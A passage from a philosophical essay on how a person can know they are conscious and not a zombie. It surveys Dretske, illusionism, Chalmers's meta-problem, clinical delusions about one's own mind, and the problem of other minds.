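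Dretske once answered that people learn about their experiences by looking at the world, much as they learn their weight by looking at the pointer on a set of scales. He later credited Andreas Kemmerling with showing him that he did not know he was conscious in the way he had supposed. The comparison has an obvious weakness, because the pointer's position depends on your weight, but the bottle's shape does not depend on whether Anna sees it.

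### Crocks and protopain

Pain seems more promising, because a pain cannot exist unless someone is aware of it. Dretske, in *The Epistemology of Pain*, agrees that a person too distracted to feel a headache is not in pain until they notice it again. Anna could therefore argue that she is not a zombie, because she feels pain and zombies do not. Dretske says he found this argument convincing until about a year before he wrote his paper.

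Dretske answers the question with an invented word, *crock*, which means a rock that you see. If Anna sees three rocks by a pond, they are crocks for her. They stop being crocks when she shuts her eyes, although the rocks themselves haven't changed. There are no crocks in a world of zombies, so Anna could argue that there are crocks by the pond and that she is therefore not a zombie. The argument is valid, but it doesn't help her. Crocks look exactly like rocks, so to know that something is a crock, she must already know that she sees it.

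Dretske thinks the same is true of pain. If you take away Anna's awareness of her pain but keep everything she was aware of, what remains is *protopain*. On his theory, a pain is an awareness of injury, stress or irritation in the body, so the protopain in Anna's toe is roughly the bruise. A patient under anaesthetic can have protopain, and so can a zombie. Whatever Anna is aware of in her toe could also be present in a zombie's toe, so Dretske asks how she knows that she has pain and not just protopain.

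One objection to the comparison is that a rock is still grey and hard when nobody sees it, but a bruise doesn't hurt when nobody feels it. If the hurting is one of the things Anna is aware of, protopain lacks something she finds in pain. Dretske can reply that she is aware only of the state of her toe, and that the hurting is her awareness of it. This fits his theory of pain, but people who reject the theory can also reject protopain.

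He also considers what follows if pain is the awareness of something, such as a bruise, rather than the thing itself. Nobody would then confuse a pain with a bruise, just as nobody confuses seeing a rock with the rock itself. But Anna could use this difference only if she were aware of her own awareness of the bruise.

### "Introspection" as a label

A person's awareness of their own awareness is usually called "introspection". Dretske agrees that Anna knows by introspection that she is not a zombie, but only because people use the word for whatever way they have of knowing their own minds. A fuller answer would have to identify what she is aware of when she introspects and which of its features show that it is an experience, as a label shows that a bottle contains beer.

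Dretske cannot find anything like this in his own case. He experiences beer bottles, but he doesn't experience those experiences. He suspects that people who disagree are confusing awareness of facts with awareness of objects. Anna may find out that she has trodden on an ant by seeing her foot come down on it. She is also aware *that* she sees the ant, but she doesn't see herself seeing it. Dretske wants to explain how she knows that she sees the ant, so her awareness that she sees it cannot be the explanation.

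William Lycan believes that an inner sense scans our mental states, but he denies that it represents experiences as having features by which we recognise them. Dretske agrees with this denial, but thinks it makes "inner sense" just another label. Joseph Levine answers that he knows he has experiences by having them, though he admits that he hasn't "the faintest idea" what mechanism is involved.

By the end of his paper, Dretske sounds less sure that people know they are conscious. He complains that "we can't do epistemology by stamping our feet" and wonders whether people's confidence comes from confusing what they are aware of with their awareness of it.

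### What you think, and that you think it

Dretske is less doubtful about whether people know *what* they think. In *Knowing What You Think vs Knowing That You Think It*, he describes three-year-old Suzy, who, like other children her age, has beliefs but does not yet fully understand what a belief is. If you ask her whether the dog is loose, her answer will be a reliable guide to whether she thinks it is. So in some sense she knows what she thinks without knowing that she thinks it.

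Dretske concedes that this example isn't enough. Suzy can tell you about the dog, and what she tells you happens to be what she thinks, but she doesn't know that it is what she thinks. Similarly, a person can see "24" on a blackboard without knowing that it is the answer to a difficult problem.

He therefore gives a second example, in which Clyde's friend Harold telephones to say that he is going on holiday for two weeks. Several practical jokers can imitate Harold perfectly, so Clyde can't tell from the voice who is speaking. He traces the call to a telephone that only Harold could have used. Clyde therefore knows what Harold said by listening, but knows that it was Harold by tracing the call. Dretske suggests that Anna may likewise know what she is thinking by introspection, but know that she thinks at all in some other way, perhaps from her parents or from Descartes. He compares this with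 memory. You can remember that you had granola for breakfast, but you can't find out that the past is real by remembering.

The suggestion fits his view of how thoughts get their content. If you know that an instrument is a thermometer, you can read the temperature from its pointer. But you can't tell just by looking that it measures temperature, because a badly designed wind gauge might look the same. You would need to know what its makers intended. Dretske thinks that brain states represent things because of the functions they acquired in the past, so you couldn't tell by looking inward that they represent anything.

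Roche and Roche, in *Dretske on self-knowledge and contrastive focus*, explain this position in terms of contrasts. Anna may know by introspection that she thinks the dog is loose, as opposed to thinking that it is asleep, but she does not know by introspection that she thinks it is loose, as opposed to hoping or fearing it.

Roche and Roche argue in *Authority without privilege* that Dretske's position is unstable. Dretske holds that when Anna thinks the dog is loose, she is aware of the proposition that the dog is loose. In his view, this is not evidence that she thinks it, because a proposition, which may be false, indicates nothing. But if so, it is not evidence of *what* she thinks either. Suppose Anna's neighbour is also thinking that the dog is loose, and knows that Anna is thinking something. The neighbour can't conclude that Anna is thinking that the dog is loose. If Anna has only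 the same proposition and the same knowledge that she is thinking something, she can't conclude it either.

I think this objection succeeds. Roche and Roche suggest that Dretske's followers should give up the claim that people have a special way of knowing their own thoughts, and say only that people are authorities on them. A car's fuel gauge is an authority in this sense, because it is the thing to consult about how much fuel is in the tank. That may be sensible, but it doesn't help Anna know that she is conscious, because her zombie twin is equally the right person to ask about the twin's own beliefs, in the functional sense.

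### Beliefs that cannot be false

When Dretske presented a draft of his zombie paper in Bielefeld, some audience members suggested an answer based on reliabilism, the view that knowledge depends on whether a belief is reliably connected with the truth. If zombies have no beliefs, then nobody can falsely believe that they are not a zombie, so by the reliabilist standard everyone who believes it knows it.

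This guarantees the truth of "I am not a zombie" just as the cogito guarantees that of "I am thinking". Dretske is a reliabilist and thinks this is the right place to look for an answer, but he gives two reasons why the answer can't be so simple.

One limitation is that the reply fails if zombies can have beliefs without experiences. Anyone who believed "I have beliefs" would still be right, but a zombie could believe "I have experiences" and be wrong. The cogito has the same limitation.

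His other reason is that a belief that can't be false may still not be knowledge. He considers a physical condition necessary for life, and therefore for having beliefs. Humans cannot live without phosphorus, for example. If a fortune teller convinces Anna that her body contains phosphorus, her belief can't be false, but she does not know that it is true. Dretske thinks she also needs grounds that indicate that her belief is true, as the look of a bottle indicates beer.

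In *I think I think, therefore I am* (2011), Dretske raises this problem for Descartes. He accepts that "I think, therefore I am" is valid and that its premise is true of everyone who thinks it. But being in Heidelberg doesn't give you a reason to believe you are in Germany unless you have a reason to believe you are in Heidelberg. So Dretske asks what reason people have to believe that they think.

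Descartes is in a better position than someone who trusts a fortune teller, because he can see why his belief cannot be false. But he sees only that *anyone* who thinks "I am thinking" is right. To apply this to himself, he must know that he is thinking it. If he says he is immediately conscious of his thought, he relies on the awareness of awareness that Dretske wanted him to explain.

### Information Anna need not be aware of

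In *How I know I am not a Zombie*, Grundmann tries to answer Dretske using Dretske's own theory of knowledge. He defends what he calls the "basic Cartesian intuition", that people know that they think, and what they think, without observing themselves from outside. He does not claim that this knowledge is infallible or comes from inner observation.

Grundmann adopts Dretske's idea that A carries the information that B is true if A would not have occurred unless B were true. A brain state does not carry the information that it represents something, because it could have occurred without the history that gave it its content. But Grundmann argues that the state's functional role does carry this information. Some states in a frog's brain trigger fly-catching because earlier states of the same type occurred when flies were passing. Without that history, the states would neither represent flies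 nor trigger fly-catching. So if Anna's brain states did not represent anything, they would not have the roles they have. Her belief that she has a mind can depend on this information even if she is not aware of it.

Lightning in a swamp could conceivably produce a duplicate of Anna whose mental states have the same functional roles but who has no history. Grundmann answers that this possibility is too remote to matter. On Dretske's theory, when Anna sees a table, her experience carries the information that one is there, even though an evil demon could conceivably give her the same experience without any table.

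Grundmann describes a way of knowing that one has a mind, rather than that one is conscious. His zombies lack every kind of mental state, whereas Anna's twin lacks only experience. The twin's brain states have the same functional roles as Anna's and can have the same history.

One could try to extend his answer to experience. If Anna were not conscious now, she would probably be asleep or under an anaesthetic, and her brain would be in a different state. On Dretske's definition, her present brain state therefore carries the information that she is conscious. But it does not carry the information that she is not a physical duplicate without experience, because such a duplicate would be in the same state. Dretske holds that people can fail to know something even when they see that it follows from what they know, so he could accept that Anna knows she is conscious but does not know that she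 isn't a zombie of this kind. Many people will find that harder to believe than the reliabilist reply.

### Explaining knowledge without evidence

Stoljar argues that "How do you know?" can be a request for evidence or for an explanation. In an example he takes from J. L. Austin, you say there is a bittern at the bottom of the garden, and someone asks how you know. You might answer "because it is booming", which gives your evidence. You might also answer that you grew up in the fens. Your upbringing there would help explain your knowledge even if you had forgotten where you grew up.

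Dretske wants Anna to name something she is aware of, so he is asking for evidence. Stoljar replies that the fact that she sees the bottle can be evidence for itself, and that she may need no other evidence. He then explains how she knows that she sees it. She sees the bottle, has asked herself whether she sees it, understands the question and is not distracted. Rationality requires people in this position to know that they see, and Anna is rational.

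Being rationally required to believe something doesn't always give you evidence for it. Suppose that an archangel, on a whim, makes Anna believe that it is Tuesday and that the bins go out on Tuesdays. Rationality then requires her to believe that the bins go out today, but she has no evidence that they do.

Stoljar's distinction is useful because Dretske assumes, but does not show, that all knowledge of facts comes from awareness of something that indicates them. But Stoljar's explanation may not go far enough. Anna can reach her conclusion about the bins from two other beliefs. She has to believe that she sees a bottle when she sees one, but not when she merely knows that it is there. The requirement explains why she should do this, but not how she can. According to Stoljar, Byrne thinks she uses facts about how the bottle looks to infer that she sees it. If a bottle can look a certain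 way when nobody is looking, Dretske can ask his question again.

Merlo (2025), in *Introspection as a (limiting) case of perception*, suggests that no inference is needed. If you see that the first egg in a row is brown and the last is white, and you understand what "darker" means, you can also know by looking that the first is darker. Merlo calls this *perceptual free-riding*, because the second piece of knowledge comes free with the first. Similarly, someone on a beach who sees that the sky is clear and understands what seeing is can know that they see it.

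Merlo applies this to pain as well. Anna knows through her sense of bodily damage that something is wrong with her toe, and along with this she knows that she feels pain there. This is the step from protopain to pain that Dretske found puzzling.

The two cases differ, because if one egg is brown and another is white, the first must be darker, but a clear sky need not have anyone looking at it. Merlo replies that you can also know by looking that the eggs are spatially related to you, which doesn't follow from their colours. On this view, the justification comes from the experience and not from the fact about the sky. That gives Anna a way of knowing without a separate inner sense. But Merlo, like Chalmers, relies on the idea that an experience can justify a belief about itself, which Dretske wanted someone to explain.

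### Awareness that reveals itself

Ramm (2024), in *How to Know That You're Not a Zombie*, agrees with Dretske that people can't find their awareness by attending to it the way they attend to a tree. Ramm's answer comes from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy that holds that awareness is *self-luminous*, meaning it reveals itself along with its objects. Buddhist philosophers who hold a similar view compare awareness to a lamp, which lights up the things around it and can be seen without a second lamp.

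On this account, Anna is always aware of her awareness in the background, as she might hear an air conditioner's hum without attending to it. Ramm also thinks being aware has a feel of its own, different from any colour, sound or pain. The brown of the bottle seems to belong to the bottle and could be there without her, but this feel does not seem to belong to anything in the world. Dretske's argument about the bottle therefore does not apply to it.

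Ramm argues that if awareness had no such feel, people would not know that they are not zombies. Since they do know this, Ramm concludes that awareness must have such a feel. To defend the first premise, Ramm considers and rejects other ways people might know. For example, Anna cannot safely infer that she is aware of the blue sky from having detected it, because a zombie could detect the sky and make the same inference.

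If there is such a background feel, Ramm has identified something that Anna is aware of and a zombie is not, which is more than a label. But the argument starts from the assumption that she knows she is conscious. Dretske grants this at the beginning of his paper, though someone who shares the doubts he expresses at the end will not grant it.

Ramm's objection to a simpler theory also counts against this one. Declan Smithies holds that having an experience is enough to put someone in a position to know they have it. Ramm replies that this helps Anna only if she already knows that she is experiencing a tomato and not just detecting it unconsciously. But a background sense of awareness would likewise seem to help her only if she already knew she had one. Ramm admits that this answer, like Smithies's, is a kind of foot-stamping, but thinks it is better because awareness does not seem to be a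 property of external objects. Anna would have to check for herself whether she has this further sense of being aware. Moore thought people could make out their awareness if they looked attentively enough, but Dretske said he found only the things he was aware of.

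## Whether certainty about experience could be mistaken

Most of the answers so far try to explain how Anna knows she has experience. Illusionists think she doesn't know it, because phenomenal consciousness does not exist. They try to explain why she is so sure that it does.

### Dennett's zimboes

In 1991 Dennett introduced the *zimbo*, a zombie that monitors itself. A simple zombie might do little more than pull its hand off a hot stove, but a zimbo also has beliefs, in the functional sense, about its own beliefs and other states. Dennett (1995) points out in *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies* that any zombie that behaves as people do must be a zimbo. If you ask Anna what it was like to answer your last question, and then what it was like to give that answer, her twin must be able to answer as she does. So the twin thinks that she is conscious and suffers pains, and if she is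 wrong, neither she nor anyone else could ever find out.

Dennett meant this to leave believers in zombies with two options. Either zimboes are conscious and the idea of a zombie is contradictory, or "consciousness" names something unconnected with anything familiar. His main example is pain. Damage sensors in a simple animal can trigger its muscles directly, but in a person, competing drives can override the damage signal. The conflict produces complaints, vows to behave differently, and memories of how awful the pain was. In his view, pain consists entirely of these effects, and zimboes would have all of them.

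He compares consciousness to health. Nobody thinks you could take away a person's health and leave all their organs and bodily powers intact, because health consists in the parts working properly. The comparison helps only if consciousness also consists in how the parts work, which defenders of the zombie argument deny.

In his 1991 book, Dennett said that we are all zombies, and explained that nobody is conscious in the mysterious way that epiphenomenalism requires. In a later article, he says that people are "not just simple zombies, but zimboes". He thinks that once you have described everything a zimbo can do, no further difference remains between a zimbo and a conscious being, so he is not saying that people are blank inside.

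### Frankish's statement of the view

Frankish (2016) introduced the name "illusionism" in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, using an example about psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. If someone seemed to have this power, scientists could accept it and revise physics, accept it and explain it by known forces such as electromagnetism, or conclude that it was a trick and work out how it was done. Dualists and panpsychists take the first approach to experience, most physicalists the second, and illusionists the third.

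Many physicalists think that introspection is partly misleading. They say that pain really has a felt quality, but that this quality only seems to be private, indescribable and non-physical. Frankish calls this *weak illusionism*. He defends *strong illusionism*, the view that pain has no felt quality at all. On this view, Anna's brain state has a physical property, perhaps a very complicated one, that usually causes her to represent herself as having a simple, awful feeling. Frankish calls such a property *quasi-phenomenal*.

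One of his illustrations comes from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. The Penrose triangle is a drawing of a solid triangle that could not exist in three dimensions. Richard Gregory built an ungainly object that looks like a solid Penrose triangle from one angle. Humphrey suggests that certain brain states are similar, because they look unremarkable to a neuroscientist but seem to the person introspecting to have impossible properties.

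Frankish says this does make us zombies in the technical sense, if a zombie lacks only phenomenal consciousness. But he rejects the usual description of zombies as dark inside. He thinks having an inner life means being aware of one's own states in a way that creates the illusion of a rich phenomenology, and Anna's twin has this awareness too. He also thinks there is something it is like to be the twin in a functional sense, since her brain represents her own states to her.

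Illusionists can therefore say that stubbing a toe is horrible, and that Anna is right to avoid it. Some critics fear that illusionism leaves no reason to care about anyone's pain. Frankish (2024) accepts that if it did, illusionists should be cautious about advocating it, even though it might still be true.

### How Carroll differs

Carroll describes Frankish as "much closer to me" than Goff is, but doesn't call himself an illusionist because, as a poetic naturalist, he holds that concepts such as "conscious" are "neither illusory nor arbitrary". Frankish looks for a felt quality, finds only brain processes, and concludes that the quality is an illusion, whereas Carroll concludes that those processes, described in another vocabulary, are the experience.

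This middle position may be hard to hold. Frankish asks what is left of a felt quality once physicalists have removed everything that makes it seem non-physical. If all that is left is a property that causes people to report a feeling, that property is only quasi-phenomenal, and calling it a feeling would be misleading. Chalmers (2018), who is on the other side of the debate, agrees in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*. He counts any view on which consciousness exists only in a functional sense as strong illusionism, because the ordinary concept of consciousness is not functional.

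By that standard, Carroll's account of what "experience" means makes him an illusionist, whatever he calls himself. He could reply that ordinary people never used the word to mean anything as demanding as the property Frankish denies. Much of the disagreement would then be about words, since both men think a complete account of Anna's pain would mention only physical things.

### The debunking argument

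The hard problem of consciousness is to explain why physical processes in the brain come with experience. Chalmers gives the name *meta-problem* to the task of explaining why people think there is a hard problem, and say such things as "I can't see how consciousness could be physical". Saying this is a piece of behaviour, so he expects that neuroscience and psychology can in principle explain it without mentioning experience. He then considers what would follow from such an explanation:

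1. Our beliefs about consciousness have a correct explanation that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

Philosophers call this a *debunking argument*. People have used arguments of the same form against belief in gods and in objective moral truths. In each case, if the explanation of a belief has nothing to do with what the belief is about, the belief could be true only by luck. The conclusion is not that nobody is conscious, though Chalmers thinks illusionism is a natural next step.

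He has three replies. The first two draw on his theory of how an experience can justify a belief it does not cause. First, if Anna's experience is part of her belief, an explanation that leaves out the experience explains her readiness to say certain things but not her belief. Second, if acquaintance justifies her belief, its causes may not matter.

The third reply is that "independent" can mean several things. Neuroscientists could explain why Anna believes there is a table in front of her by describing only her brain, and her brain could have been in the same state without any table. Her belief is still justified, because the table helped to cause it. So the second premise is plausible only if an independent explanation is one in which consciousness plays no causal role and is not part of, or made up of, anything that does the explaining. The answers then depend on what experience is:

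| Sense of "independent" | Anna's belief about the table | Her belief about her pain, if pain is non-physical and has no effects | Her belief about her pain, if pain is a brain state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation does not mention the thing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same processes could have occurred without the thing | Yes | Yes | No |
| The thing does not help to cause the belief | No | Yes | No |
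| The thing is not part of the belief or of what explains it | Yes | No, if Chalmers's theory of belief is right | No |

The argument is therefore much stronger against epiphenomenalists than against physicalists. Epiphenomenalists have to rely on the claim that the experience is part of the belief.

Chalmers admits that some discomfort remains and develops it into a second argument, which his first two replies don't answer. It concerns only *intuitions*, meaning our dispositions to judge and say things about consciousness. If something independent of consciousness explains these dispositions, it would be a coincidence if they were also correct. Such a coincidence would be strange, so they are probably not correct. He thinks the best reply is that consciousness realises the processes behind our reports and so causes those reports. Even then, it seems lucky that consciousness, rather than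 something else, plays this role. He suggests that a satisfactory theory would show that these processes are by nature grounded in consciousness, but says nobody has such a theory yet.

Frankish offers another argument, which does not assume that experience would have to be non-physical. When something resists physical explanation and can be detected from only one point of view, the simplest explanation is often that it is an illusion. Experience fits this description, and Anna can't be sure it is an exception, because she can't use introspection to check how accurate her introspection is. Scientists could check her introspection by examining her brain, but Frankish says the qualities she seems to find in herself do not show up there.

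This argument is weaker than it looks, because the features that make a supposed psychic power suspicious do so because better-attested facts count against it, and a realist thinks nothing is better attested than pain. In *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, White doubts that solving the meta-problem would break the deadlock. Each of the main theories of consciousness can give its own account of why people find consciousness puzzling, and White thinks we cannot choose between these accounts without first assuming one of the theories.

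### Why creatures without experience might report it

A debunking argument needs an explanation of what people say about their experience. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, sketches one in *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia* (2025). He disagrees with Yudkowsky's claim that beings would be extremely unlikely to talk about qualia (the felt qualities of experience) unless they had them.

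It is trivial that an exact physical duplicate of Anna would talk as she does. Alexander therefore starts with creatures that have human abilities and no experience, without assuming that they report any. He tries to work out what they would have to say:

1. Like people, these creatures can report some of their mental processing but not all of it. Shown the words "Paris in the the springtime", they may report only one "the", because the part that speaks receives the text after other parts have tidied it up.
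2. Someone shows one of them a rose and asks how it knows that the rose is red. It can't describe the pigments in its eyes, since it may know no biology. Nor would it say that its mouth just moved, because it can tell deliberate speech from a spasm.
3. So it says that it received some visual information and judged from this that the rose was red.
4. The information can't be a verbal description, because the creature can quickly sketch the petals and the bend of the stem. It is probably something like a two-dimensional grid.
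5. The colours in the grid can't appear as numbers, as they do in an image file. Nobody could read thousands of numbers in a tenth of a second, but the creature recognises the scene in that time.
6. So it reports that each point in the grid has a colour that it grasps immediately and can't break down any further.

Alexander asks how this report differs from a person's claim to experience the mysterious redness of red. He finds the result confusing. It helps epiphenomenalists by suggesting that people would talk about experience even if experience had no effects, but they still have to accept that the talk is true only by coincidence. He thinks the result may help illusionists most, though he adds that it does not explain why there seems to be someone there to appreciate the colours.

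The fifth step needs some repair. Speed alone doesn't show that the creature's brain avoids numerical codes, since a phone can process an image file made of numbers in far less than a tenth of a second. The step should instead rely on the reporting part of the brain having no access to the code. The creature can tell red from green and say which is which, but can't say how. Chalmers's machine with the red tricycle is in the same position.

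With that repair, the sketch makes it plausible that a creature without experience would call red simple and indescribable. It explains less well why the creature would insist that no physical account could capture redness, or that its pains matter. The argument is also a thought experiment about what such a creature would say, and Alexander assumes throughout that it can do whatever a person can.

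### Whether seeming to be in pain is being in pain

Many philosophers think that illusionism refutes itself. A stick that looks bent in water may still be straight, because how it looks can differ from how it is. But they argue that if Anna seems to herself to be in pain, she surely is in pain, because being in pain is just a way of seeming. Frankish quotes John Searle's version of the objection, that for consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality". Descartes similarly remarked that he might not be seeing light but certainly seemed to see it.

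Frankish answers that this depends on what "seeming" means. If seeming to be in pain means having an experience that feels just like pain, then anyone who seems to be in pain has an experience. But illusionists use the word in a functional sense. When they say that Anna seems to be in pain, they mean that her brain represents her as having a painful feeling, and that she judges and acts accordingly. A brain could represent this falsely, as a map can show a mountain that isn't there. Illusionists also reject the objection that the representation must itself feel painful to be about pain. They say it is about pain because of its causes or its role in her thinking.

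Another version of the objection is harder to answer. If Anna doubts that there is a green patch on the wall, she can say instead that there seems to be one. That claim is already as cautious as possible, so she can't fall back on saying that there only seems to seem to be one. Frankish grants that we have no everyday way to correct such reports, but being cautious about the wall does not make Anna an authority on her own mind. He borrows Dennett's suggestion that her authority may resemble a novelist's authority over a story. Nobody can correct the novelist about what the hero had for breakfast, but that doesn't show that the breakfast really happened.

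Chalmers agrees that strong illusionism is coherent. People commonly think that they see detail and colour across their whole field of view, and he thinks they are wrong. Their mistake need not be an extra experience of detail. It can be just a false judgement, and a strong illusionist says the same about all experience. He rejects the view for a simpler reason:

1. There are times when people feel pain.
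2. Strong illusionism implies that nobody ever does.
3. So strong illusionism is false.

The argument imitates G. E. Moore's proof of an external world, in which he held up his hands. Illusionists could try to accept the first premise, that people feel pain, by saying that they feel it in the functional sense. Chalmers thinks illusionists should reject the premise and say that people's brains merely register damage and evaluate it negatively. In his view, introspection makes it obvious that people feel pain in the ordinary sense, and illusionists who grant that have to explain why brain processes come with a feeling.

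Chalmers and illusionists agree that Anna finds it obvious that she feels pain. They also agree that illusionism predicts this, so it is not evidence against illusionism. But Chalmers says his evidence is that people feel pain, not that they find it obvious. An illusionist replies that this is not evidence, because it is the claim in dispute. From that point, they have no common premise to argue from.

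Kammerer argues in *How can you be so sure?* (2022) that defenders of this argument cannot show that its first premise has the support it needs without begging the question. In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), his reply to critics, Frankish says that the complaint that illusionists deny the data also begs the question. This is a fair point about the argument's use in a debate, but it doesn't show that Anna has no good reason to accept the premise. If she does feel pain, she may have evidence that she can't use against an illusionist.

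Illusionists still need to explain how the illusion works. Frankish says his article is meant to motivate a research programme and does not contain a detailed theory. Chalmers finds the illusionist's side of the exchange more interesting, but he thinks neither side has a satisfactory answer to the charge that its view is absurd.

### Why experience feels undeniable

People can usually accept that an illusion is an illusion. Two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in different directions can still look unequal after you measure them, but you have no trouble believing that they are equal. Kammerer points out in *Can you believe it?* that people often react differently when told that experience is an illusion. They say that the idea is crazy or makes no sense, or that nobody could sincerely believe it. He calls the task of explaining this reaction the *illusion meta-problem*.

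Kammerer tests two leading theories against it. The philosopher Derk Pereboom suggests that introspection may represent our states as having qualities they lack, much as vision may represent colours as being on the surfaces of things. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, which depicts a complicated set of processes as a simple, fluid-like awareness that takes hold of things. Both theories can explain why the illusion persists even in people who accept them. But Kammerer argues that neither explains why calling experience an illusion seems absurd. People might find it no harder to believe that a model of attention misleads them than to believe that two lines that look unequal are the same length.

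Kammerer connects the reaction with the intuition behind Searle's objection. An illusion is a false appearance, so anyone who feels that appearance and reality are the same in the case of experience will feel that there can't be an illusion of experience. An illusionist therefore has to explain where that intuition comes from. Perhaps people's basic idea of an illusion is a misleading experience, so when they try to imagine an illusion of experience, they imagine another experience.

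Schwarz, a philosopher of rational belief, explains part of the phenomenon differently. A robot that revises its beliefs by Bayes's theorem has to treat its evidence as certain, but its camera never makes it certain of anything about the outside world, since the camera might be faulty. Schwarz proposes giving the robot extra "imaginary" propositions, one for each kind of input, and having it become certain of those. The robot might then think it knew something beyond doubt that no physical description captured. Kammerer objects that being certain of something is not the same as feeling directly presented with it, and Schwarz agrees.

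Kammerer says that if illusionists solved the meta-problem, they could answer the charge that their view is incredible by saying that their theory predicts this reaction. This would remove an objection without giving a reason to believe the theory, since people would also find illusionism incredible if it were false.

### Whether a brain could pass on infallible knowledge

Another objection is that even if one part of a brain had infallible knowledge, it could not pass that certainty on to the rest. Suppose that one group of Anna's neurons somehow knew infallibly that she was in pain. For her to say so, that group would have to send a signal to the neurons that move her mouth. Any physical signal can be corrupted, for example by a stray particle of radiation, and the neurons that received it would have no infallible way of telling whether this had happened. They could therefore know only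 fallibly that she was in pain.

Frankish uses a similar point against acquaintance. To think or talk about her pain, Anna has to represent it, and that process can fail. He concludes that Anna could never communicate the certainty of acquaintance, either to other people or to the parts of herself that reason, remember and plan, so it would make no difference to her psychology.

Defenders of acquaintance can accept much of this, since Chalmers claims infallibility only for beliefs that last about as long as the experience itself. But the objection does undermine the common use of acquaintance to support statements like "I am absolutely certain that I am conscious." People produce such a statement through many fallible steps, and their confidence in it can't be a sign that nothing went wrong.

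The objection does not show that Anna is mistaken, however. Her hearing depends on a chain of fallible processes, but she still knows that the fridge is humming when she hears it. Likewise, she can give up the claim to be infallible about her pain and still say that she knows about it. An illusionist needs the much stronger claim that introspection goes wrong every time anyone seems to feel anything.

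### People who are wrong about their own minds

Some neurological and psychiatric patients are sincerely and greatly mistaken about themselves. People with *Cotard's delusion* may say that they are dead, that their organs are gone, or that they do not exist. In 1880, the French neurologist Jules Cotard described a 43-year-old woman who said she had no brain, nerves or stomach and did not need to eat. Berrios and Luque (1995), in *Cotard's Syndrome*, analysed 100 cases. Of these patients, 86% had such delusions about their bodies, 69% had them about their existence, and 89% were depressed.

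These patients show that people can hold a self-defeating belief. The thought "I do not exist" is false whenever someone thinks it, yet some people seem to think it anyway. Their cases are also a reason not to treat sincere conviction as proof. But the patients deny something they have, which is the opposite of the mistake made by Anna's zombie twin, who claims something she lacks.

*Brain Dead Yet Mind Alive* (Charland-Verville et al., 2013) describes a patient who reasoned rather like Descartes. The man, aged 48, had tried to electrocute himself, and eight months later he told doctors that his brain had died. He accepted that his mind must be alive, since he could see, hear, think and remember. He could not explain how his mind could be alive when his brain was dead, but he was sure that both were true. A scan found unusually low activity across large areas at the front and sides of his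 brain. A zombie's brain, by contrast, would have the same activity as the brain of the person it duplicates.

*Anton's syndrome* is closer to what illusionists describe. Patients with the syndrome are blind because of damage to the visual areas of the brain, but they say that they can see, and they may describe things that are not there. Gabriel Anton, after whom the condition is named, reported in 1899 on a seamstress, Ursula Mercz, who did not notice that she had gone blind, although she was well aware of her trouble finding words. If such patients have no visual experience at all, a person can be wrong about whether they have a whole kind of experience.

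But these patients may have some visual experience. Goldenberg and colleagues (1995), in *Imagery Without Perception*, studied a patient, H.S., who had lost nearly all of the primary visual cortex and denied being blind. They suggested that sounds and touches gave H.S. vivid mental images, which H.S. took for sight. If so, H.S. was mistaken about where the experience came from. Even if the patients have no visual experience, they still hear voices and feel pain, and they bump into furniture, so a doctor can find out that they are wrong. Nobody could find out that Anna's zombie twin is wrong by watching her or scanning her brain.

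People with *depersonalisation* feel detached from their own thoughts, feelings or bodies, and many say that they feel like robots. A standard questionnaire for the condition includes a question about whether their words seem to come from an automaton. *Depersonalisation Disorder* (Baker et al., 2003) describes 204 people with the condition, which had begun at an average age of about 23. People with depersonalisation usually know that they are not robots, and say that it is *as if* they were. They find this distressing, and a being without experience could not be distressed in the ordinary sense of the word.

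There is some evidence that people with depersonalisation are missing part of their emotional response. In *Autonomic Response in Depersonalization Disorder*, Sierra and colleagues (2002) showed unpleasant pictures to 15 patients with the disorder, 15 healthy people and 11 people with anxiety disorders. The depersonalisation patients' skin showed a weaker response, measured by how well it conducted electricity. So when these patients say that something has gone flat, they may be accurately reporting a real change, in which case their introspection works at least roughly.

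## How anyone can know that others are not zombies

If Anna's evidence that she is conscious is her own experience, she has no such evidence about anyone else. Suppose her neighbour Ben stubs his toe and says it hurts. Anna hears him and sees him limp, but she doesn't feel his pain, and a zombie in his place would limp and complain in exactly the same way.

In the firelight calculation, Anna's experience raised the probability that she was conscious to 1 from almost any starting odds. Ben's complaint, like Anna's own statement, doesn't change the odds. So to be confident that he is conscious, she needs a reason to start with a high probability that he is.

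The question of how anyone can know that others have experiences is called the *problem of other minds*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* distinguishes it from the everyday difficulty of working out what someone is feeling, which arises only if they feel something. A. J. Ayer thought that knowing about the past was less of a problem. Nobody alive saw the Battle of Hastings, but that is an accident of when we were born, whereas "it is not an accident that one is not someone else". Telepathy wouldn't solve the problem. If Anna seemed to feel Ben's pain, the pain she felt would be her own, and she would still have to find out whether he was in pain too.

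### Hats, coats and automata

Descartes mentions the possibility in the Second Meditation. He looks out of a window and says, as anyone would, that he sees people crossing the street. But he sees only hats and coats, which could cover automata, so he must be *judging* that they are people. He was making a point about perception and did not ask how he knew that the people had minds.

In the fifth part of the *Discourse*, Descartes had already described two tests for telling a machine from a person. The first is language. He could imagine a machine that cried out that you were hurting it when you touched it in a certain place, but not one that could arrange words to answer whatever anyone said to it. The second is flexible action. He thought a machine might do some things better than any person but would fail at others, because it would need a separate arrangement of parts for each situation,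 whereas people can use reason in all of them.

Anna's zombie twin would pass both tests. She could answer any question that Anna can, because the same brain activity moves her tongue, and she could deal with a burst pipe or a lost passport just as well. The tests detect a missing mind only if the mind has to help produce the behaviour, as Descartes believed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he implied that a body without a mind might still walk or sing. If physical causes are enough for conversation too, a good conversation shows only that the brain is working.

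Chalmers told Carroll about a philosopher in Dublin who worried that many other philosophers were zombies. The philosopher took Chalmers to lunch, asked him a lot of questions about consciousness, and told him at the end that he had passed. Carroll pointed out that a zombie could have passed too.

### Arguing from one's own case

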